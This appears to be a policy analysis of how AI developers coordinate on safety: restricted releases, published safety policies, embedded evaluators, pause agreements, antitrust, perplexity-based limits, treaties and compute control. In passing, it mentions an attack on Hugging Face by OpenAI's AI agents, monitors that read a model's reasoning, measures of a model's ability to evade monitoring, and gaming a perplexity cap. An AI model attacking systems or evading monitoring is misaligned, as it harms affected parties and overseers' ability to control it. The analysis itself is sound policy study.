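Anthropic's restriction therefore lost much of its effect after 16 days, when the public could buy a model of similar ability, though only with filters on. Anthropic began selling a comparable model of its own, Claude Fable 5, to the public 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview. In July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which was weaker but open-weight, so Moonshot could not enforce filters on downloaded copies.

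Tiered access has lasted better. Anthropic has kept its Mythos models for selected customers while selling the Fable models to everyone, and in September OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations before releasing it to paying users. Tiered access costs a company less than withholding a model, because it can still sell to most of its customers. But OpenAI was not imitating Anthropic, since it started its tiered access scheme in February, two months before Mythos Preview.

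### Writing down the rules

Written safety policies spread much further. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By March 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published policies and noted similar documents from IBM and Samsung.

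Anthropic was not the leading developer when it started this in September 2023. OpenAI, whose GPT-4 was then the most capable model, was the first to follow. This is some evidence for Amodei's concession that a company can set an example without being in the lead, and it weakens the case that Anthropic must lead to have influence.

Governments are partly responsible for the spread of safety policies. Britain asked leading companies to publish theirs before its November 2023 summit. The companies at Seoul promised to have theirs ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and most of the later policies appeared around then. No one can know how many of those companies would have written one just because Anthropic had.

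The policies also varied in how much they required. METR checked the twelve for nine common elements, six of which are below.

| Element | Policies that had it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Internal or external oversight | 10 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 |

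Promises to stop were among the least common elements, and the policies of xAI, Cohere and Nvidia had neither kind. Cost may be part of the reason, since a promise to stop could cost a company far more than a promise to update a document. But it doesn't explain everything, because only seven policies committed the company to testing that would bring out a model's full abilities, even though such testing is much cheaper than halting development.

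The promise to pause demanded the most of developers and was also the least durable. Anthropic itself dropped its main commitment to pause in February 2026. By then, publishing a safety policy was becoming a legal requirement. California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026, so Anthropic had to keep publishing one but could still remove the promise to pause.

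### Letting outsiders in

A much quicker test of the race to the top came in autumn 2026. On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting "embedded evaluators", independent experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and called on governments to require other frontier companies to host them too.

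The leaders of three rival developers endorsed Amodei's essay the day it appeared. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the essay was published at 10 a.m. Eastern time. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, endorsed it an hour later, OpenAI's Sam Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis at 7 p.m. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too.

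Putting the idea into practice took longer.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days after Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | OpenAI says outsiders will assess its models during training, but names no partner or terms of access | 10 |
| Late September | Six companies sign a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight | About 18 |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces that a METR team has begun to receive employee-like access | 33 |
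| 16 November | OpenAI announces pilots with four outside organisations | 65 |
| 31 December | Deadline for the six companies to hire outside auditors | 110 |

The September entries come from *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The December deadline comes from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), which lists the six companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX.

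OpenAI copied the idea but offered less access than Altman had promised. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with limits on what they can see. The pilot in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lasts six weeks. By comparison, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

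The limits on conversation drew the most criticism. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

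In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but says they don't meet Altman's pledge. He points out that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. The accord calls only for independent auditors or evaluators and doesn't specify employee-like access, so a weaker joint promise can give a company an easier standard to meet than the one its rival set.

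Anthropic's own programme has limits too. Stan reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators published because they worried about trade secrets (*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, 2026). According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic made heavy redactions, but METR's inspectors could still publish their main conclusions and disclose whether those depended on redacted material. Apollo has similar rights at OpenAI.

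Before most of these terms existed, over 100 researchers and heads of organisations tried to set a standard in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter asks that evaluators get the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, and that redactions be temporary and narrow. It also says evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

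On the day of the letter, Anthropic announced a partnership that seems to fall short of that last condition. The evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, had formed a business group with Anthropic in 2025 to help clients use Claude. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. For Anthropic that is about $200 million a year, a small sum for a company that raised $81 billion in November. Sharing secrets with outsiders may be a bigger burden than paying them, and both companies limited that sharing.

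### A moratorium that scientists kept

Biologists once gave up something more valuable than some secrecy. In the early 1970s, they learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a modified bacterium might escape and spread cancer-causing genes or antibiotic resistance.

In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. By most accounts, scientists working openly complied.

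The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, roughly 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules matched to the risk of each experiment, but they kept a ban on the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of this research, issued guidelines that its grant holders had to follow.

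Scientists had several reasons to comply. The request covered only part of their work, and they knew a meeting would soon reconsider it. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent the technique, signed the letter, so the people asking for restraint were giving up their own experiments. Many researchers also hoped regulating themselves would prevent harsher laws.

A scientist would also have gained very little by breaking the moratorium secretly, because academic credit comes from publishing, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the breach. But an AI developer can benefit from a secret model, for example by using it to speed up its own research.

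Compliance became less reliable once there was money to be made. In 1977 the journalist Nicholas Wade reported in *Science* that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, had broken the NIH rules while racing to clone the gene for insulin. They had used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified, though they later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. Such norms could not restrain secret weapons work. The Soviet Union started a large covert programme in the 1970s to apply the new genetics to biological weapons.

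### What makes a safeguard spread

In these cases, practices that took little effort to adopt spread among a small group of similar organisations, but withholding a product stopped being effective once someone else offered an equivalent.

| Case | What the first mover gave up | When others could do the same | Who followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Two kinds of experiment, for about seven months | Already | Nearly all scientists working openly |
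| GPT-2, 2019 | Publishing the full model for almost nine months | Within six months | At least two teams, until two students published an equivalent |
| Safety policies, 2023 | Some freedom to change course | Already | Eleven other companies in 18 months, often without a promise to stop |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | General sales for about two months | Within 16 days | Not OpenAI, which sold a similar model with filters |
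| Embedded evaluators, 2026 | Some secrecy | Already | OpenAI in part; four other companies agreed to hire auditors |

The moratorium is the clear exception, because scientists gave up valuable work and their colleagues still followed. This suggests that whether others follow depends on how much they would gain by refusing. In 1974, a scientist who refused would have gained little and damaged their reputation. In April 2026, OpenAI would have lost sales by keeping GPT-5.5 from its customers, including sales it could win while Anthropic's best model was unavailable.

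Safeguards also differ in how many developers must adopt them before they work. Outside evaluators can find a fault at OpenAI even if Google doesn't use outside evaluators. But restricting access to a hacking tool does little good if anyone can buy a similar one elsewhere. Persuading most developers to restrict access is therefore not enough, as the GPT-2 case showed.

Close competition helps some safeguards spread and hinders others. Companies with similar products compete for the same recruits and face the same public, so they quickly notice and respond to one another's promises. But if a rival is only a few weeks behind, withholding a product protects the public for only a few weeks. A leaked research method could also help that rival take the lead, so companies have a stronger reason to limit what evaluators see.

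It is harder to show that any company copied another. Shortly before Amodei's September essay, details had emerged of an attack on Hugging Face by a group of OpenAI's AI agents, and Berkowitz describes lawmakers looking for ways to crack down on AI 51 days before an election. All the companies therefore had reason to promise something. Some of the ideas also didn't come from Anthropic. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing an industry standards body that Hassabis had proposed in July.

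Even so, Altman promised the same "employee-like access" that Amodei had described hours earlier. Anthropic probably influenced which safeguard OpenAI promised, even if public pressure explains why OpenAI promised one at all.

So far the newer practices have spread mainly among American companies. None of the twelve developers in METR's count of safety policies was Chinese, and no Chinese company is among the six that agreed to hire auditors. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making its accord binding. A binding accord could stop American signatories from backing out, but it would not get evaluators into Chinese companies such as Moonshot or DeepSeek.

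## How the number of parties decides whether an agreement holds

Companies that won't hold back a model on their own might agree to do so together. Such an agreement is harder to keep when it includes more companies.

### When one refusal is enough

Suppose N developers promise to pause, and each independently breaks its promise with probability p. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

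If each developer independently has a 10% chance of breaking its promise, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two developers, 41% with five and 65% with ten. To keep that overall chance to 10%, each developer's own chance could be at most about 5% with two developers and about 1% with ten.

The leading developers may not act independently, because they have similar investors and watch the same rivals. If they always kept or broke the agreement together, the chance of a breach would be 10% regardless of how many there were. The size of the group could also affect p, since a developer that expects someone to cheat has less reason to keep the agreement itself.

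Even a well-meaning developer may break an agreement. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes several well-meaning people who each estimate whether an action that affects everyone would do good. If any of them can take the action alone, whether it happens depends on the most optimistic estimate.

Suppose releasing a certain model would do harm, with a value of −1, and developers' independent estimates of this value follow a bell curve around the truth with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the release to be good. The chance that at least one developer makes this mistake is 29% with two developers, 58% with five and 82% with ten. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" suggests that people in this position should defer to the group. If five developers released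 the model only when a majority favoured it, the chance of a harmful release would fall to 3%.

### Bargains between sellers

Companies that fix prices also have to resist undercutting each other. In the standard economic model, N equal firms sell the same product and share the profit that a monopoly would make. One firm can cheat by charging slightly less, which wins it the whole market until the others notice. They then cut their own prices, and no firm makes a profit again.

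Let δ be the value today of a dollar of profit one period from now. Cheating earns the full monopoly profit once, while keeping the agreement earns a share of 1/N in every period. Keeping it is at least as good if

(1/N) × 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/N

Two firms can therefore sustain the agreement if δ is at least 0.5. Five firms need 0.8, and ten need 0.9.

A period in this model is the time the other firms take to discover cheating and respond, so faster detection allows a larger group. Suppose firms value next year's profit at 80% of this year's. If they can detect cheating within three months, up to 18 firms can sustain an agreement. The limit falls to five firms if detection takes a year, and to two if it takes two years.

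The result also assumes that retaliation hurts the cheater. If a few months of secret training gave an AI developer a permanent lead, the threat of retaliation would not deter it from cheating, however patient it was. Retaliation would also be dangerous, because the other developers would punish the cheater by racing again.

Experiments suggest that cooperation breaks down at quite small group sizes. In *Two are few and four are many*, Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler (2004) set up laboratory markets in which two to five sellers repeatedly chose how much to produce. Pairs often held back output to raise their joint profit. Groups of three produced about as much as theory predicts for independent rivals, and groups of four or five rarely held back.

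These sellers could not talk to one another, and they played for small sums. In a later experiment with price-setting firms, Miguel Fonseca and Normann (2012) found that conversation raised profits in groups of every size, and most in medium-sized ones. AI developers can also talk, within the limits of competition law, so four of them might be able to cooperate even though four silent sellers could not. This matters because about two developers are usually within three months of the leader in general capability, but about four are within six months.

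### How teams trade safety for speed

Without an agreement, a close race can also make each developer less careful. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

The result depends on how much the teams dislike losing to one another, which is represented in the model by a parameter called enmity (e). When e is 0, a team is as happy for a rival to succeed safely as to succeed itself, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

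If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses

s = lead / e, up to a maximum of 1

where a lead of 1 is just enough to pay for full safety. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. For example, suppose full safety takes six months and the leader is two months ahead. At full enmity, the leader does only a third of the safety work, and the risk of disaster is 67%. If enmity is 0.5, the risk is 33%. A leader three months ahead would then take full precautions.

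With more teams, the gap between the best two is usually smaller, which raises the risk. The table assumes full enmity and capabilities spread at random over a range four times as wide as the capability advantage a team gives up to be fully safe.

| Number of teams | Risk if no team knows any capabilities, even its own | Risk if every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 23% |
| 5 | 20% | 45% |
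| 10 | 60% | 65% |

In every row, the risk is higher when teams know how close their rivals are. A team that sees a rival right behind it cuts safety to almost nothing. It would cut less if it couldn't see the others, because it might be comfortably ahead.

The model leaves out negotiation and regulation, and it assumes that only the winner's AI matters. That assumption fits the present poorly, because several companies sell AI systems that have passed the same capability thresholds, and any of those systems could cause harm.

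### Openness and the concentration of power

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that if developers share their methods and code, followers can catch up more easily. This shrinks the leader's advantage and leaves it less room to slow down for safety just before a dangerous step. He also argued that openness can spread the gains from AI more widely and let outsiders help with safety, and that sharing safety methods doesn't make the race closer in the same way as sharing methods for making AI more capable.

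An agreement complicates this, because its members need to know whether the others are complying. In the price-setting model, information about rivals makes cooperation easier, but in *Racing to the Precipice* it makes the race more dangerous. An inspector could provide the benefit with less of the danger by reporting only whether each company has stayed below an agreed limit, which would tell competitors less than a published score would.

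The main objection to having only one developer, even if fewer developers make agreements easier, is that it would have no rival to check its power. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, write in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". They lead one of the competitors, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

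Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of trying to use its AI to seize control of a country. With one developer, there is a 10% chance of an attempt, and no equally capable company could oppose it. With five, the chance of at least one attempt rises to 41%, but there would usually be other developers with similar AI to resist it. An agreement that slows all five equally preserves this protection, but merging them into one project would remove it.

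### What each additional member buys

When one developer pauses alone, its nearest rival's lag limits the delay. For a group that pauses for d months,

delay to the world's first crossing = the smaller of d and the lag of the first developer outside the group

The table applies this to a long pause, using lags from 2026. OpenAI's 16 days come from the UK government's cyberattack tests in April, Google's 42 days from general capability scores in October, and the last two lags from Raschka's comparison in December. Because the lags come from different tests and dates, the delays are only illustrative. The last column assumes that each member has a 10% chance of breaking the agreement and that any breach reduces the delay to zero.

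| Who pauses | First developer outside | Longest possible delay | Average delay with possible breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | 16 days | 14 days |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Google | 42 days | 34 days |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Moonshot | 93 days | 68 days |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Moonshot | Amazon | 177 days | 116 days |

OpenAI's membership adds up to 26 days, Google's 51 and Moonshot's 84. The order matters, because if Google joined and OpenAI refused, the limit would still be 16 days.

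Larger groups achieve a longer average delay here, even though a breach is more likely. Adding Moonshot raises the average delay as long as its chance of breaking the agreement is below 47%. If the other members would keep pausing after a breach, adding a member could never shorten the delay. The case for a small agreement is therefore strongest when one breach would make everyone else quit.

With these lags, an agreement among every American developer would cause no more delay than one among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Amazon, Meta and xAI are further behind than Moonshot, so their promises add no delay unless Moonshot makes one too. Other measures show a longer American lead, which averages about seven months on Epoch AI's index. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that an American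 pause might gain about six months, and thought that a US-China agreement would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

A joint American pause could also delay Chinese companies that train on American models' answers, because they would have no stronger model to copy. Suppose Moonshot is 93 days behind and the Americans stop for a year. If the pause doesn't slow Moonshot, the world's first crossing comes about three months late. If Moonshot is delayed by a quarter of the pause, the crossing comes about six months late, and if it is delayed by half, about nine months late.

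Amodei's September essay proposes a similar progression. He wants each company to admit outside evaluators first, then companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He says the three steps need not happen strictly in order. In the table, the second step would gain at most 93 days, much less than the extra year or two he hopes for.

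### Coordinated pausing

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, described how a group of developers could stop together. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside experts test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it, and does the same for similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models too.
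4. The first developer contains the model, studies why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

During a pause, developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research. This avoids the main disadvantage of pausing alone, because every member stops and restarts in roughly the same position.

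Short lags make the third step difficult. A rival 16 days behind could cross the threshold while the first developer is still testing its model and telling the others. The warning would also reveal that the capability is achievable, which could encourage a developer outside the scheme to pursue it. Lowering the threshold would help by triggering the pause earlier, but it would also stop harmless work more often. Alaga and Schuett want pauses to be rare, and they leave open where the threshold should be and which models count as "similar".

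They also say participants should not release the weights of frontier models, so Moonshot would have to stop releasing the weights of its best models to join.

### Competition law

An agreement to stop making products looks much like a cartel. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines the scheme under the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually treat agreements to limit output as illegal without considering any justification. The legal risk depends on which of Alaga and Schuett's four versions of the scheme developers use.

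| Version | Why developers pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Collective agreement | They have promised one another | High, because a court could treat it as an automatically illegal limit on output |
| Shared auditor | Each has a contract with the same auditor | Lower, though one company's failed test still restricts another's products |
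| Legal requirement | The law orders them to | Mostly removed |

Promises, warnings to rivals, inspections and penalties make a pause work, but they also make it legally risky because they help prove that competitors made an agreement.

Developers that agree to pause might not be able to defend themselves against an antitrust claim by citing safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they needed a ban on competitive bidding because price competition would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause that prevents a catastrophe, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits from individual states.

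He suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance on safety agreements. A law requiring developers to stop at set thresholds would solve the problem more completely, but he considers it the least likely remedy in the near term. He opposes a general exemption because AI companies could use it to hide ordinary collusion. That risk is real because a small group of companies that can monitor one another closely is well placed to fix prices as well as to keep a pause.

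### A limit based on perplexity

The developers' staff have described the problem in similar terms. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the race to a game in which everyone would be better off cooperating, but each player gains by defecting. In the July letter *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of the leading developers asked the US government to support an international effort to create tools for slowing automated AI research, but they did not ask for a pause.

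Even supporters of that request seriously disagreed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google signed it even though he thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also signed, and in November he suggested such a tool. In Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposed a shared measure based on how well a model predicts text during pretraining. The measure is

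log-perplexity = the average of −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

A lower value means better prediction. At 0.7, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 50%.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a replacement for the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning.

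A small change in the limit could greatly change when a developer reaches it. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as before. At that rate, it would fall from 0.70 to 0.68 in 47 days, compared with 11 months at the old rate. Choosing one end of Pachocki's range over the other would therefore change when OpenAI reaches the limit by about as much as Google's 42-day lag in the table.

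Altman and Brockman supported the idea on 30 November. They argued that shared rules would stop cautious companies from being left behind, and said OpenAI's own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. In the price-setting model, detection and punishment hold an agreement together.

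On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded with his company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called perplexity an excellent research tool but said it has three drawbacks when used as a limit, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarises in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

Perplexity doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability, compared with 149 for o3, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thinks that developers could make a model's perplexity look worse without making the model less capable, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he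 considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour.

OpenAI's record supports the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the perplexity of OpenAI's models barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, although the models became far more capable. Ivanov tried to measure this effect in open-weight models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among models with equal perplexity, capability still rose about 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%.

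If the same is true of closed models, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress. If it did halve it, a developer outside the agreement who started 93 days behind and kept its full speed would catch up after 186 days. The world's first crossing would come 93 days late, as it would after a complete 93-day pause.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.56. Measuring loss per character would correct this, but the companies would still need a common test text that none of them had used in training.

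In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) still think a limit on pre-training perplexity would be better than nothing. They think it is easier to cheat than it looks, but harder to cheat than a rule that lets a company proceed once it has written a convincing argument for safety. Lifland and his colleagues prefer caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

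The two companies have at least begun to exchange information that developers rarely reveal, and because there are only two, each can easily see whether the other has responded. A limit would need Google's agreement within weeks and a Chinese developer's agreement within months.

### The Paris Call and proposed treaties

Governments can bind companies that would not agree voluntarily, but so far they have mostly produced declarations. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's article *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings of serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

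The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. If it had included a pause, Google's absence would have limited the delay in the table to 42 days. Absences weaken its actual promises less, because a warning from OpenAI can help Anthropic even if Google does not take part.

The voluntary White House accord includes Google and Meta. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

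Proposed treaties are much stricter. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. A later proposal by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban large training runs and research towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Inspectors would verify compliance mainly by tracking chips.

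Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead the agreement through an executive council, which could later add other powerful states. The council could respond quickly because few governments would have to approve a change, while the rules would still apply to as many countries as possible. Members would offer other countries security and access to AI for permitted uses, and could impose sanctions on those that refused. As a last resort, members would disrupt a dangerous project.

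This design separates the number of parties that make decisions from the number that must obey. Two governments may bargain more easily than ten companies could, and each can order all the companies in its country to stop. A national law would also avoid the antitrust problem that a private agreement creates.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would delay useful AI, give up America's technological lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some new openings for authoritarian power. They wrote in late 2025 that the political will for it did not yet exist, and they suggest building up to the full agreement in stages. The agreement would also depend on both countries staying in it. If the United States and China each had a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, it would have about a 35% chance of lasting five years.

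## How much leverage control over computing power gives

Governments don't need every developer's consent to slow AI development if they control the chips that developers need. Chips are easier to control than training methods or weights, which anyone can copy, because they are physical objects that a few companies make, sell and house. Treaty proposals that would have inspectors track chips depend on this, as does the wider field of compute governance (steering AI development through chips and data centres).

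### Few suppliers

The AI chip supply chain has the fewest companies in its early stages. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC uses them to manufacture nearly all the leading AI chips, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the high-speed memory those chips need. A government that can tell these firms whom to supply can influence developers in countries where its laws don't apply. The United States has done this since October 2022 with export controls that cover both chips and the machines for making them.

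The chips then go to a fairly small group of owners. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same combined peak speed. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

| Company | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | Owned or rented |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million, probably less than half of it for Google DeepMind | Mostly owned |
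| Meta | About 2.3 million, shared with its advertising and content systems | Mostly owned |
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Mostly rented |
| Anthropic | At least 1 million | Mostly rented |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Mostly owned |

When a developer rents computing power, regulators can also influence it by setting rules for the company that supplies it. Anthropic even rents from a competitor, xAI. In 2026 it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2.

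However, these five developers together probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips. The rest ran smaller developers' models, recommendation systems and many other applications. The share left for these other uses may shrink. If OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their computing power each year while the world's total triples, their joint share would grow from 20% to about 80% within five years.

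China has much less computing capacity in any one place. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, estimates that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents and will have 141,000 by early 2028. But the capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If that continues, Horinger would have less than 3% of the largest site's capacity in early 2028, even after expanding.

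Even 7% is a lot of computing power. An H100 working at 40% of its peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so about 32,000 of them could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in that time. On paper, Horinger could complete the same run in about 36 days. Whether that is enough to produce a dangerous model depends on how efficiently Horinger's users can train.

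### How efficiency spreads an ability

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. More developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and every developer gets better performance for the same money (the performance effect). *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had described the same effects for training data.

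In their model, money buys operations and operations buy performance:

operations = spending × operations per dollar

performance = f(operations), where f improves as algorithms do

Training an AI model to a given level of performance gets cheaper as chips and algorithms improve. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The number of operations AI chips delivered per dollar doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the operations needed for that kind of task about every nine months.

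Language models seem to have improved faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on one scale and estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate,

operations needed after t years = operations needed now / 6^t

The table starts with an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train.

| Years later | Operations needed | H100s needed for a 90-day run |
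|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 |

Cheaper chips reduce the cost further. If operations per dollar also double every two years, an ability that costs $100 million today will cost about $12 million in a year and $1.4 million in two.

These figures depend heavily on how fast the number of operations needed falls. If it halves only every nine months, as it did for image classifiers, the ability will still take 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations after two years, more than five times as many as in the table.

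The richest developers benefit from the same improvements, so Pilz and colleagues expect them to keep reaching new abilities first. How long they stay ahead depends on the gap in computing power and how fast everyone is improving:

lag in years = ln(leader's compute / follower's compute) / ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use them. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, effective compute grows sixfold a year on a fixed compute budget, and 24-fold if the budget also quadruples each year.

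| Leader's advantage in compute | Lag with fixed budgets | Lag if all budgets quadruple each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4.6 months | 2.6 months |
| 5-fold | 10.8 months | 6.1 months |
| 10-fold | 15.4 months | 8.7 months |
| 100-fold | 30.8 months | 17.4 months |

When every developer is growing quickly, even a tenfold advantage in computing power amounts to a lead of less than nine months. That is close to the gap of about seven months between the best American and Chinese models.

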